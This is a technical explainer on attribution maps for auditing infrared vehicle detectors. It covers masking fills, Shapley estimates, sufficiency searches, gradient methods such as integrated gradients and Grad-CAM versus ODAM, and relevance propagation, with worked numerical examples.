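
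Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether D-RISE can expose a shortcut by training a detector on images with a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign. On images without dots, the detector did about 11 per cent worse on hydrants and 13 per cent worse on stop signs. When they moved the dot onto empty background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map correctly highlighted the dot. This is good evidence that the method works, but the test used a conspicuous cue in everyday photographs.

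### Masks that look hot or cold

In most infrared images used for detection, brighter means hotter, so a black patch looks like the coldest thing in the frame. If the ground has a grey level of 110 and a vehicle 180, the vehicle is 70 levels brighter than the ground, but a black mask is 110 levels darker, so it has more contrast than the target. When the detector's score falls, the cause may be what looks like a cold object next to the vehicle, and not the loss of what the mask covers. If the detector has learned that parked trucks are colder than the trees behind them, a black patch could also count as evidence for a truck.

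The soft edges of the masks cause further trouble. Where a mask has a value *m* between 0 and 1, the software blends the image with the fill:

masked pixel = *m* × original pixel + (1 − *m*) × fill

With a black fill and *m* = 0.5, the hot vehicle's brightness drops from 180 to 90, which is darker than the uncovered ground, so the vehicle now looks cold.

checkmaite's *XAITK Tutorial*, a guide to running masking software used in US defence testing, describes the same problem in general terms. If the detector is looking for white objects on a dark background, black masks may have little effect because they blend in, while white masks imitate the target. The tutorial recommends filling with the average grey of the dataset, which was about 111 in its example. For infrared this is better than black but still unreliable, because automatic gain control shifts the grey levels from frame to frame.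 In the earlier gain-control example, the ground was at 90 and the truck's hull at 100, so a fill of 111 would be twice as far above the ground as the truck. After one very bright pixel had reduced them to 9 and 10, the masks would be 102 levels brighter than the ground and look like fires.

A safer fill is the local background, such as the median of a ring of pixels around the target's box, recalculated for each frame. This takes almost no computing time. But the ring may include a road or a second vehicle, and a flat patch lacks the texture of real ground. The fill also barely changes the image where it covers ground of the same brightness, so the map may understate how much the detector relies on the surroundings.

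Blurring the covered area keeps its average brightness and adds no hard edge. *On Thin Ice* (2025), one of the few studies to compare blurring with other fills for an object detector, uses a constant background fill, random noise and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels on wildlife conservation images. On a small hot vehicle, a blur of that size removes the detail but leaves most of the heat. The centre of a uniform vehicle 30 pixels by 12 keeps 77 per cent of its contrast, or 54 of the 70 levels in the example above. The mask would hardly change the output of a detector that relies on a warm blob, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the vehicle did not matter.

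| Fill, with ground at 110 and vehicle at 180 | Covered vehicle compared with ground |
|---|---|
| None | +70 |
| Black (0) | −110 |
| White (255) | +145 |
| Local background (110) | 0 |
| Gaussian blur, 5 pixels | +54 at the centre |

Inpainting fills a masked region by extending the surrounding pixels into it. *A Novel Deep Learning based Model for Erythrocytes Classification and Quantification* (2023) uses both blur and inpainting in maps of blood cells, and describes the inpainted version as easier to read. If the mask covers only a vehicle's exhaust, inpainting replaces it with something close to the temperature of the hull, which is a fair approximation of a vehicle with a cool exhaust. But when the mask covers half the vehicle, inpainting may extend the other half into the gap and restore the heat that the mask was meant to remove. Inpainting also has to run once for every mask. It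 therefore suits a few chosen regions better than thousands of random masks that each hide half the frame.

Published tests of these fills on infrared detectors appear to be lacking, so the choice has to be based on arithmetic like this and on trying more than one fill. If the same region stands out with both a local background fill and inpainting, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of the fill. This check doubles the number of runs.

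The auditor must also apply the masks after gain control. Masking the raw counts with zeros would put the ground and hull in the same example at grey levels 242 and 243, when they are normally ten levels apart. A mask in a far corner of the sky would therefore nearly erase a truck it doesn't touch, and every region of the map would seem important. Masking the 8-bit image avoids this, as does keeping the stretch settings from the unmasked frame. Neither method reproduces what the camera would have shown if the covered object had really been cold, because the gain would have changed too.

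The last difficulty is the size of the cells. At 2,000 metres an average DSIAC vehicle measures 30 by 12 pixels, so it fits inside a single 40 by 30 cell of the standard D-RISE grid. Each mask shifts the grid at random, so a cell boundary will sometimes cross the vehicle. But two cues ten pixels apart still share a cell in 75 per cent of masks. Neighbouring cells also sometimes match by chance, so the two cues are both hidden or both visible in 87.5 per cent of masks (ignoring the soft edges). The resulting map can show that the vehicle matters but can hardly separate the effect of its exhaust from that of its wheels.

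Cells 5 pixels wide would be fine enough to isolate a wheel at that distance, but they would divide the whole frame into 12,288 cells, compared with 256 in the standard grid. Keeping the same number of masks per cell would take about 240,000 runs, or 56 minutes per image at the speed of the YOLOv3 test. If the auditor masks only the vehicle and a narrow margin around it, 36 cells and about 700 runs are enough, but the map won't show whether the detector relies on the road or the treeline. A coarse map of the whole frame followed by a fine map of the vehicle could cover both. Another drawback of very fine masks is that a scatter of 5-pixel patches looks much like a field of small infrared targets unless the fill matches the background closely.

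### Dividing the score fairly: Shapley values

The totals from D-RISE rank the regions but have no natural unit. Shapley values divide the detection's score among the regions so that the shares add up to the whole. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are image regions, and the winnings *v*(*S*) are the detection's score when only the regions in the set *S* are visible.

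Imagine uncovering the regions one at a time in a random order. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in the score at the moment it appears, over all possible orders. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula for *d* regions:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain region *i*, and |S| is the number of regions in the set. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the regions in *S* come before *i*. The second is the rise in score from adding *i* to the set.

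For example, a tank might be divided into two regions, rear and front. The detector's score is 0.02 with both hidden, 0.50 with only the rear visible, 0.12 with only the front visible and 0.80 with both visible. The rear adds 0.48 if it is revealed first and 0.68 if it is revealed second, so its value is the average, 0.58. The front adds 0.10 or 0.30, so its value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.78, which is the difference between the scores with the whole tank visible and with it hidden.

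An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of regions. That is four runs for two regions but more than a million for twenty, and Sarpong and Commey regard anything beyond about twenty as generally infeasible. KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, estimates the values from a sample of the combinations. It fits a formula that gives each region a fixed contribution, to be added whenever the region is visible:

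v(z) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

Each *z* is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and φ₀ is the score with everything hidden. The fit gives a mask with *k* visible regions this weight:

weight = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* regions out of *d*. With twenty regions, a mask that shows or hides just one has a weight of 0.05, about 49,000 times that of a mask that shows ten, because it gives much more information about that one region. If the fit used every combination, the contributions would be exactly the Shapley values.

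In practice KernelSHAP uses a few hundred or a few thousand masked images, so the contributions it estimates have a random error and two runs give somewhat different maps. It forces the contributions to add up to the right total even when the individual ones are wrong, so a correct total does not show that the map is accurate. The map also doesn't show how regions work together, because it gives each region a single fixed contribution. In the tank example, the front contributes 0.10 alone and 0.30 alongside the rear, but the map reports only 0.20.

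Most users first group the pixels into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, to keep the number of regions small. The map then cannot show anything smaller than a patch. Infrared pixels can be grouped only by brightness, so near thermal crossover a patch may include both hull and ground. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) reports that smoothing and segmentation, the division of the image into patches, affect explanation quality more than the choice of masking method does.

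A Shapley value also depends on what the auditor puts in place of a hidden region. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If "absent" means 0 for both, each input gets half the credit. If the first input stays at 1 when it is absent, the second gets all of it. Both are correct answers to different questions. Similarly, if hidden regions of an infrared image were filled with the same grey level as the hull, covering the hull would change nothing and the exhaust would get all the credit. *BSED* (2023), a Shapley method designed for detectors, takes a black image to mean "no information", but black in an infrared image does carry information about temperature.

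Hogan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, applied KernelSHAP to detectors for drones and ground vehicles. He enlarged the target's box by 50 per cent, divided it into superpixels, filled the hidden ones with the image's average pixel value, and scored each masked image much as D-RISE does. The resulting values can be negative, unlike plain D-RISE totals. For one car, the map showed that glare on the rear window counted against the detection.

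Hogan also placed a marker in the centre of every car in a set of visible-light drone images and checked how often the most important superpixel coincided with it. The two overlapped with an IoU of 0.5 or more in 70 per cent of cases for boxes at least 27 pixels across, and in 52 per cent for smaller boxes. In the half-resolution frames that Mital and colleagues used, the average vehicle at 2,000 metres is only about 15 pixels long, so a map of important superpixels could easily highlight the wrong part of it.

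Hogan masked only the area around the box to save runs, expecting distant regions to contribute little. That expectation would be wrong for a detector that recognises tanks by the range where the army filmed them, and the map would still divide all the credit among parts of the tank and its immediate surroundings.

### Searching for the regions that are enough

A third approach looks for a small set of regions that restores the detection when everything else stays hidden. The simplest version is a greedy search. It tries each region in turn, keeps the one that helps most, tries all the others alongside it, and continues until every region has a place in the order. Recent versions judge a set *S* by two runs of the detector:

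value of S = score with only S visible + 1 − score with only S hidden

A set of regions gets a high value if it is enough to restore the detection and removing it destroys the detection. With 50 regions, the search makes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 trials of two runs each, or 2,550 runs. With 100 regions, it makes 10,100 runs.

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by not retesting every region at every step. The method works in phases, each of which begins by measuring how much every remaining region would add and accepting the best one. It then sorts the others by comparing their gains with that region's. Suppose, for illustration, that the cut-offs are 50 per cent and 2 per cent, and the rear of a tank adds 0.50. A wheel that adds 0.30 remains a candidate in the current phase, a strip of road that adds 0.10 waits for the next phase, and a patch of sky that adds 0.005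 is permanently discarded. The method retests the strongest candidates a few at a time, up to 16 when there are 50 regions, and accepts or postpones them. When the gains become too small compared with that of the last accepted region, it starts a new phase.

Gu and colleagues tested the method on COCO photographs with two networks that find objects from a text description, Grounding DINO and Florence-2.

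| Test | Runs per detection, greedy | Runs per detection, PhaseWin |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, correct detections, 50 regions | 2,549 | 537 |
| Grounding DINO, correct detections, 100 regions | 10,100 | 2,853 |
| Grounding DINO, missed objects, 100 regions | 10,100 | 2,160 |
| Florence-2, correct detections, 50 regions | 2,548 | 2,184 |

The saving is nearly five-fold in the best of these cases and only 14 per cent in the worst. It depends on evidence coming in blocks, where the rest of a block adds little once one part is visible. Gu and colleagues attribute the poor result for Florence-2 to a weaker block pattern. The insertion score measures how quickly the detection returns as regions reappear. On the first test in the table, it was 0.48 for PhaseWin, 0.52 for the greedy search and 0.44 for D-RISE with 5,000 masks. Part of the two searches' lead over D-RISE is built in, because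 they choose their regions by nearly the same quantity that the score measures.

None of this work used infrared images, where the masked starting image is itself a problem. On a black frame, a patch of bare ground with a grey level of 110 looks like a warm object in a cold place, so the detector might report a vehicle when the search uncovers ground. Starting from a heavily blurred frame or one filled with local background avoids this, but leaves some heat or texture visible before the search uncovers anything.

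A sufficient set of regions may also be only one of several. Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Explain Once*, searched for sufficient regions in all the boxes of an image at the same time. For an image with ten objects, their method needed 271 runs of a YOLO detector, against 2,071 for their earlier tool, which was designed for classifiers. One of the explanations it found for a person was the person's foot. The detector could recognise the person from the foot alone, but it may not have needed the foot when the whole body was in view. The method also keeps every explanation inside the detected box, on the assumption that the box contains all the necessary information, so it cannot find a background cue.

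Similar problems arise when a search removes regions. If a hot exhaust and a clear outline are each enough for a detection, hiding only one changes little, so both seem unimportant. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) describes a search that can hide two regions at once to find such combinations. With 50 regions, the first step has 1,225 pairs to try, compared with 50 single regions.

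### XAITK-Saliency and the cost of a map

Auditors can use existing software for this instead of writing their own. In *Xaitk-Saliency*, Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2024) describe an open toolkit from the US company Kitware that includes D-RISE and other masking methods. They say that attribution maps "may play a critical role" in verifying AI models, and give two worked examples in support, one comparing object detectors. The toolkit is part of JATIC, the US defence department's collection of tools for testing AI, and a companion package connects it to JATIC's common format for datasets and models. xaitk-jatic's *Utils* documents a command that takes a labelled dataset and a detector and saves a map for every detection.

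The user sets the number of masks, the size of the grid, the chance that a cell stays visible, and the fill. The defaults and examples suit photographs. XAITK-Saliency's *Tutorial* fills the masks with the average red, green and blue values that its detector expects (123, 116 and 103). In an infrared image copied into three identical channels, this creates a slightly brown patch, a colour that no infrared frame contains. One settings file in checkmaite's tutorial sets the fill to 111, 112 and 11, which would make the masks olive green. The 11 is probably a mistake for 111. An infrared user should give all three channels the same value. According to XAITK-Saliency's *DRISEStack* page, the fill can also be an array, so the user should be able to supply a whole background image made by blurring or inpainting.

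For small targets, the toolkit has an alternative to the D-RISE grid, with the cell size set directly in pixels. The toolkit can also slide a single patch across the image, but the default patch has a radius of 50 pixels and moves 20 pixels at a time, so it would cover a distant DSIAC vehicle three times over. A radius of 3 pixels and steps of 2 pixels would suit such a vehicle better, and would take about 200 runs to cover it and a narrow margin.

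According to the checkmaite tutorial, a reasonable map may need 1,000 masks or more, and small boxes need more than large ones. In its example, a map of a person made with 200 masks was noisy, while 1,000 masks were enough to pick out the face, arms and foot. At the speed of the YOLOv3 test, 1,000 runs take 14 seconds, so mapping 10,000 test frames would take 39 hours, or eight days with 5,000 runs per frame. Newer hardware and smaller detectors reduce these times, but someone still has to look at the maps. The tutorial therefore advises mapping only selected images, such as those on which two detectors disagree.

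The colours in the finished map can also mislead. The toolkit's values can range from −1 to 1, but D-RISE maps usually occupy only a small part of that range. If the software stretches the colours to fit each map, the strongest region turns red even when its value is close to zero and the whole pattern is noise. The user can check for this by repeating the map with a different random seed, which should move noise but not a real cue. To make a map exactly reproducible, the user has to record the seed and run the mask generator on a single thread, because results can vary slightly with several threads even when the seed is the same.

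## Tracing a detection back through the network

An auditor with access to a network's weights can start from a detection's score and calculate backwards, layer by layer, how strongly each pixel or feature-map cell affected it, without masking anything. Most of these methods use gradients, which are the rates at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. Running the network once forwards and once backwards is often enough. Zhao and Chan (2023) report in *ODAM* that their method takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, compared with about three minutes per image for D-RISE with 5,000 masks.

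Tracing a detection back through the network requires usable gradients. Suppliers often deliver a compressed version that rounds its internal values to 8-bit integers, so its output changes in small jumps and its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The auditor then has to ask for the original network and check that both versions return the same boxes.

### Which number to explain

A backward calculation starts from a single number, the explained output. A detector produces several numbers for each candidate box: a score for each class, four numbers for its position and, in YOLOv5, an objectness score. The auditor picks one of these and takes it before non-maximum suppression, because that step only keeps or deletes boxes and has no useful gradient. The auditor therefore records which grid cell the displayed box came from and explains that cell's candidate every time.

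Explaining a class score is usually safer than explaining the confidence that the squashing function turns it into. In YOLO detectors, each class has its own squashing function, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor, *p*(1 − *p*) for a confidence of *p*. At a confidence of 0.99 the factor is about 0.01, so a plain gradient map becomes fainter but keeps its pattern. In Faster R-CNN, the classes share one function that makes their confidences add up to 1. The confidence for "T72" therefore also rises when the BMP2 score falls, so its map mixes evidence for the T72 with evidence against the BMP2.

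The class and the position of a box can have different explanations. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) makes five maps for each detection: one for the class score and one each for the left, top, right and bottom edges. It first converts the network's raw position values into image coordinates, because the edge maps would otherwise explain adjustments to a preset box. With one marine debris detector, the maps for the top and bottom edges highlighted the upper and lower halves of the box, but versions with other backbones did not show this pattern. In everyday photographs, Zhao and Chan found that class maps concentrated on the middle of an object, while position maps extended to its edges.

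An infrared detector could locate a vehicle by the contrast between its hull and the ground, and classify it by its hot engine deck. At thermal crossover, the detector's boxes would become inaccurate while its class scores stayed high, and a map of the class score alone would not show the problem.

Zhao and Chan also merge the five maps into one by taking the highest value at each point. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, object that merging changes only the picture, because each explanation still belongs to one output. The objection is sound for an audit, since a merged map doesn't show whether the exhaust affected the class or only the position. Position maps also need care with signs, because moving the right edge to the right makes the box larger, while moving the left edge to the right makes it smaller. A method that discards negative values therefore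 shows evidence for a larger box in the right-edge map and for a smaller box in the left-edge map.

As with D-RISE, the auditor can also explain why a detector assigned the wrong class. When a detector labelled a dog as a cat, Padmanabhan and colleagues thought it had mistaken the highlighted pixels for a long tail. This is an interpretation, because the map shows only where the pixels are.

### Gradients at the pixels

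The simplest map gives each pixel the gradient of the explained output *s* with respect to that pixel's brightness *x*:

gᵢ = ∂s / ∂xᵢ

1. Run the detector on the image and store the activations, the values that each layer produces.
2. Set the gradient of the explained output to 1 and that of every other output to 0.
3. Work backwards. At each layer, multiply the gradients by the rates at which the layer's outputs change with its inputs, and add up the results for each input.
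4. Stop at the image, where every pixel now has a number.

If a pixel's gradient is 0.02, brightening that pixel by one grey level raises the score by about 0.02. Many programs drop the gradient's sign and display only its size. In infrared the sign is worth keeping, because a positive value means the detector would score the object higher if that spot looked hotter, and a negative value means it would score the object lower.

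The usual software needs another change for infrared images copied into three channels. Programs written for colour photographs often keep the largest of a pixel's three gradients. But the three copies always change together, so the correct gradient for the infrared pixel is the sum of the three. For example, a network first trained on photographs may have units that respond to colour differences, with gradients such as 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The usual program would show 0.5, but the correct gradient is zero because a grey image cannot activate a pure colour difference.

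Plain gradient maps are noisy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Many units in the early layers respond to local contrast, and inactive units pass little or no gradient back, so the map tends to trace hull edges, the horizon and stray bright pixels. Gain control makes this worse when the scene varies little in temperature. If the frame spans only 100 counts, stretching it to 256 grey levels turns sensor noise of two counts into noise of about five grey levels.

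The network's layout can also create a pattern in the gradients. When a 3 by 3 grid of weights moves along a row two pixels at a time, it covers every other pixel twice and the rest once, so their gradients can alternate too. Padmanabhan and colleagues saw a sharp checkerboard in their maps for Faster R-CNN. On a vehicle 12 pixels long, such a pattern could be mistaken for real detail.

SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added (*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, 2026). The amount of added noise has to suit the image. A standard deviation of 25 grey levels, a tenth of the full range, may be harmless in a colour photograph, but it is two and a half times the contrast of a hull that is ten levels brighter than the ground. Guided backpropagation blocks negative gradients as they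 pass back through the network. People in Padmanabhan and colleagues' user study preferred the two methods combined. A map that people like may still be wrong, and guided backpropagation in particular needs to be tested by randomising the network's weights and checking whether the map changes.

A more basic problem is saturation. A gradient measures the effect of a small change to the current image, so it can be zero for the cue that caused the detection. If an exhaust is already much hotter than it has to be for a detection, changing it by one grey level makes no difference, and the exhaust does not appear on the map.

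### Integrated gradients and the black baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline, an image that represents the absence of evidence, and ends at the real image. With *x*′ for the baseline, the attribution of pixel *i* is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

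The integral is the pixel's average gradient as α goes from 0 to 1 and the baseline turns into the image. In practice, the auditor makes a series of blends of the two, calculates the gradient of the same candidate's score for each blend, averages the gradients and multiplies by the pixel's total change. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

In their example of saturation, the output rises in step with the input until both reach 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the plain gradient is zero. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

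A black baseline image, which Sundararajan and colleagues call the natural choice for object recognition, hides cold cues from the attribution in infrared. After a min–max stretch, the coldest parts of every frame are at or close to zero, which is black. The factor (*x* − *x*′) is zero for a black pixel, so that pixel gets an attribution of zero however much the detector relies on it.

Suppose a detector has learned that parked trucks are colder than the ground, and it computes its score by subtracting the hull's grey level from the ground's and multiplying the result by 0.01. The ground is at 110 and the hull at 0, so the score is 1.10. All three baselines below have a score of zero, and each gives attributions that add up to 1.10.

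| Baseline | Attribution to ground | Attribution to hull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Local background (110) | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| White (255) | −1.45 | 2.55 | 1.10 |

With the black baseline, the auditor would conclude that the detector relies only on the ground and not on the truck. The local background baseline is more useful because it compares the scene with the same ground without a truck. But it attributes nothing to the ground itself, so it could hide a detector's reliance on the terrain. Comparing maps from two baselines is a simple precaution. The auditor should also check what a baseline of zeros represents in the software. Some detectors first subtract an average brightness from the image, and zeros inserted after that step represent mid-grey, not black.

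The baseline's own score also matters. When Cui and Fan gave a black image to DETR, a transformer-based detector, it still returned boxes with class scores. If a candidate scores 0.3 on the baseline and 0.8 on the image, the map divides up only the difference of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero. Cui and Fan accept that it often won't be, but argue for a black baseline anyway because zero is the natural reference point for pixel values. That argument is weak for infrared images after gain control, where zero marks only the coldest thing in the frame.

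### Grad-CAM and the trouble with averaging

Grad-CAM stops the backward calculation at a late layer of the network instead of continuing to the pixels. That layer's feature maps respond to patterns larger than single pixels, so the result is less noisy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for networks that label images, caption them or answer questions about them. The method has three steps.

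1. Calculate the gradient of the score *s* with respect to every cell of every feature map *A*ₖ in the chosen layer.
2. Average the gradients of each map over its *Z* cells to get one weight for the map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ,ᵢⱼ
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results cell by cell and set negative totals to zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The software then enlarges the map to the size of the image.

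The second step causes trouble in a detector. Suppose a layer has two feature maps, each divided into four cells that cover different parts of the scene, and the image contains two T72s. The auditor wants to explain the detection of one of them, tank A. The detection's score depends only on the features in tank A's cell, so the gradients in the other cells are zero.

| | Tank A | Ground | Tank B | Road |
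|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient for map 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for map 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Grad-CAM** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Gradient × feature in each cell** | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradients are 0.2 for the first map and −0.1 for the second. Tank A gets 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 and tank B gets 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. The road gets −0.4, which the last step sets to zero. Grad-CAM therefore highlights tank B more strongly than tank A, although tank B had no effect on the score.

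Averaging makes sense for a network that only detects whether an image contains a tank, but in an object detector it discards information about which tank the score belongs to. ODAM (Object Detector Activation Maps) keeps this information by multiplying each feature by the gradient in its own cell, as in the last row of the table. Zhao and Chan first smooth the gradients over neighbouring cells to reduce noise, and adapt the amount of smoothing to the object's size. Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++, another version for detectors, also weights locations separately.

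Zhao and Chan compared the methods on COCO photographs, using a detector called FCOS.

| | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest point lies inside the object's box | 26.7% | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| Share of the map's total on objects that falls on the wrong ones | 77.0% | 71.0% | 34.8% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 92.8 | 73.4 | 72.7 |

The deletion score measures how quickly the detection fades as the highest-ranked pixels disappear. ODAM barely beats D-RISE on this measure, although its lead on the other two is large. A map scores well on those two by staying on the object, so a correct map of a detector that relies on the road would score badly. Zhao and Chan acknowledge this. They also propose a training method that produces more sharply separated maps, but it made the deletion score slightly worse, at 74.5. More importantly for an auditor, it changes the detector,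 so the new maps do not explain the detector the supplier delivered.

Even with ODAM's correction, the result is an approximation. Cui and Fan point out that multiplying a feature by its gradient assumes the rest of the network is linear, which can cause large errors. For example, if the later layers have saturated and no longer respond to a strong feature, its gradient is zero here too.

Transformer detectors such as DETR calculate attention weights, which set how much each location contributes to the features for a particular box. In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) combine these weights from several layers into a map without using gradients. They tested the method on everyday photographs, dark scenes and street scenes. They also note earlier findings that raw attention weights often do not reflect the basis of a decision. A location can have a large weight and still supply features that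 later layers ignore.

### One cell for a whole vehicle

Grad-CAM and ODAM cannot show anything smaller than one cell of the layer they use. At 5,000 metres, the average DSIAC vehicle is about 12 pixels long and 4 high. In a layer with a stride of 32, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image, so the vehicle can fit inside one cell and fill about 5 per cent of it. When it does, the exhaust, the wheels and the ground around them all get the same value. Enlarging the map by the usual interpolation spreads that value into a blob up to 64 pixels wide, about five times the length of the vehicle. The interpolation, rather than the detector, gives the blob its soft edges and bright centre.

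The detector itself may have lost the detail by then. According to *PICANet* (2026), shrinking feature maps can weaken the response to a tiny infrared target, and enlarging them again does not fully restore it. A layer with a stride of 8 suits small targets better, but the same vehicle still spans only two or three cells, too few to separate an exhaust from a rear wheel. Earlier layers are also less specific to a class, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at telling classes apart as they moved to earlier layers.

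The common advice to use the last convolutional layer can fail completely in YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. Their necks compute the stride-32 map last, after the stride-8 map. A small vehicle usually gets its box from the stride-8 map, and the stride-32 map cannot affect that box. The gradients at the stride-32 map are then all zero, so the explanation is blank. An auditor could mistake this for a sign that the detector has no evidence for the vehicle. The chosen layer has to feed the detection head that produced the box, and the auditor should report which layer it was.

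A cell's receptive field may cover most of the frame, so a high value in the tank's cell can also partly reflect the treeline. Pixel-level methods can trace that influence further back, but their results are noisier.

### Passing the score through every layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation goes back to the pixels, but shares out the score instead of calculating how it would change. It starts with the explained output and divides it among the units in the layer before, in proportion to what each one contributed. With *a*ⱼ for the activation of unit *j*, *w*ⱼₖ for the weight between units *j* and *k*, and *R* for relevance, the basic rule is:

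Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ′ aⱼ′wⱼ′ₖ ] × Rₖ

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and receives contributions of 3 from a hot-spot feature and 1 from an edge feature, the features are assigned relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. The process repeats back to the image, and the total relevance stays the same at each step. Real networks need extra rules because positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, making the denominator close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that two networks with identical outputs for every possible image can get different relevance maps because their internal calculations differ.

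*DetDSHAP* (Hogan and Aouf, 2025) adapts a related method, DeepSHAP, to YOLOv5 and YOLOv11. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by comparing each unit's activation on the image with its activation on background samples.

First, the detector processes the image while the software records the input and output of every activation function, the simple curve that the network applies to each value between layers.

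Next, the software keeps the candidate boxes that overlap the target box with an IoU of at least 0.7 and sets the rest to zero. In a detector with several classes, it also sets the objectness score and the target class score to 1.

Finally, the software passes the contributions backwards. At each activation function it multiplies them by Δy/Δx, the change in output between background and image divided by the change in input. For example, if the input to SiLU, YOLOv5's activation function, rises from 0 to 2, its output rises from 0 to 1.76, so the multiplier is 0.88. The ratio is unstable when the input hardly changes, and this ruined the maps, so Hogan and Aouf use the ordinary gradient when the change in input is below one millionth.

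The auditor can choose any box as the target, including the true position of a vehicle that the detector missed. The 0.7 threshold may then be too strict for small vehicles. If a candidate and the true box both measure 30 by 12 pixels and are offset by two pixels in each direction, their IoU is 0.64. The software would discard the candidate, and if there were no closer one, the map would be empty.

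The choice of background samples matters for the same reason as the choice of baseline in integrated gradients. If the samples and the image all show the same range at dawn, the range should get little or no credit, even if the detector depends on it.

Hogan and Aouf tested DetDSHAP on visible-light images taken from a car and from drones. For a car in snow, its map traced the edges of the bonnet, grille and headlights, and marked bright patches of snow as evidence against the detection. Grad-CAM produced a broad blob over the bonnet and windscreen. Hogan and Aouf also outlined the strongest pixels and measured the overlap with the vehicle's true outline. An earlier relevance-propagation tool for YOLOv5 did better overall but much worse on low-confidence detections, where DetDSHAP still performed well.

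Hogan and Aouf's other test is more relevant to what the detector uses. They repeatedly removed the filters (the grids of weights that produce feature maps) with the smallest contributions. With DetDSHAP's scores, they could remove about 80 per cent of the parameters of a detector with one class and keep its accuracy. With relevance propagation, accuracy fell after they removed the first 10 per cent of filters and never recovered to more than half its original level. This is good evidence that DetDSHAP's scores are better for finding filters the detector can do without. But they retrained the detector for ten epochs (passes through the training data) after every removal, so the remaining filters could take over the work of those removed. The original detector may therefore have used the filters they removed.

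The methods differ in how much of the network an auditor must be able to reach.

| Method | Access needed | Calculations per map | Smallest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Gradients back to the image | 1 | Pixel |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients back to the image | 20–300 | Pixel |
| Grad-CAM, ODAM | Activations and gradients at one layer | 1 | Cell |
| Relevance propagation | Weights and activations at every layer, with a rule for each type of layer | 1 | Pixel |
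| DetDSHAP | The same, plus background samples | About 1 per background sample | Pixel |

A supplier could support the first four methods in the table's first three rows with a service that returns gradients but not weights. Relevance propagation and DetDSHAP need the whole network and may need new rules for a new architecture. For example, the relevance-propagation tool that Hogan and Aouf used for comparison did not support YOLOv11.

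### What the maps have shown in infrared

Few published studies apply these methods to infrared targets, and most of those try to improve networks rather than audit them. *Bag-level Classification Network for Infrared Target Detection* (McCurley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) uses class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, to choose features for a classifier that labels each pixel as target or background. The training labels record only whether an image contains a target, which avoids the cost of having people mark target pixels. McCurley and colleagues tested the method on four infrared target-recognition datasets of varying difficulty. In *Discriminative Feature Learning with Imprecise, Uncertain, and Ambiguous Data* (McCurley, 2023), a different way of selecting and combining features found targets about as well as class activation map methods.

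This work treats a map as useful if it falls on the target, but an auditor can't assume that a correct map will. A network that learned from image-level labels could recognise the range behind the tank instead of the tank itself, and a correct map would then highlight the range. Using that map to select features for the next classifier would make that classifier rely on the range too.

In *Dynamic High-frequency Convolution for Infrared Small Target Detection*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made attribution maps for six networks that find tiny infrared targets, including DNANet, ILNet and SCTransNet. These networks mark target pixels instead of drawing boxes, and the maps explain the prediction in the target's region. In these maps, the target's immediate surroundings had the strongest influence. Cloud edges, building outlines and vegetation texture, sometimes far from the target, also affected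 the prediction.

Li and colleagues present example maps but did not measure what share of the influence came from the background or how often the background influenced a prediction. They also did not remove the clouds or buildings to see whether the predictions changed.

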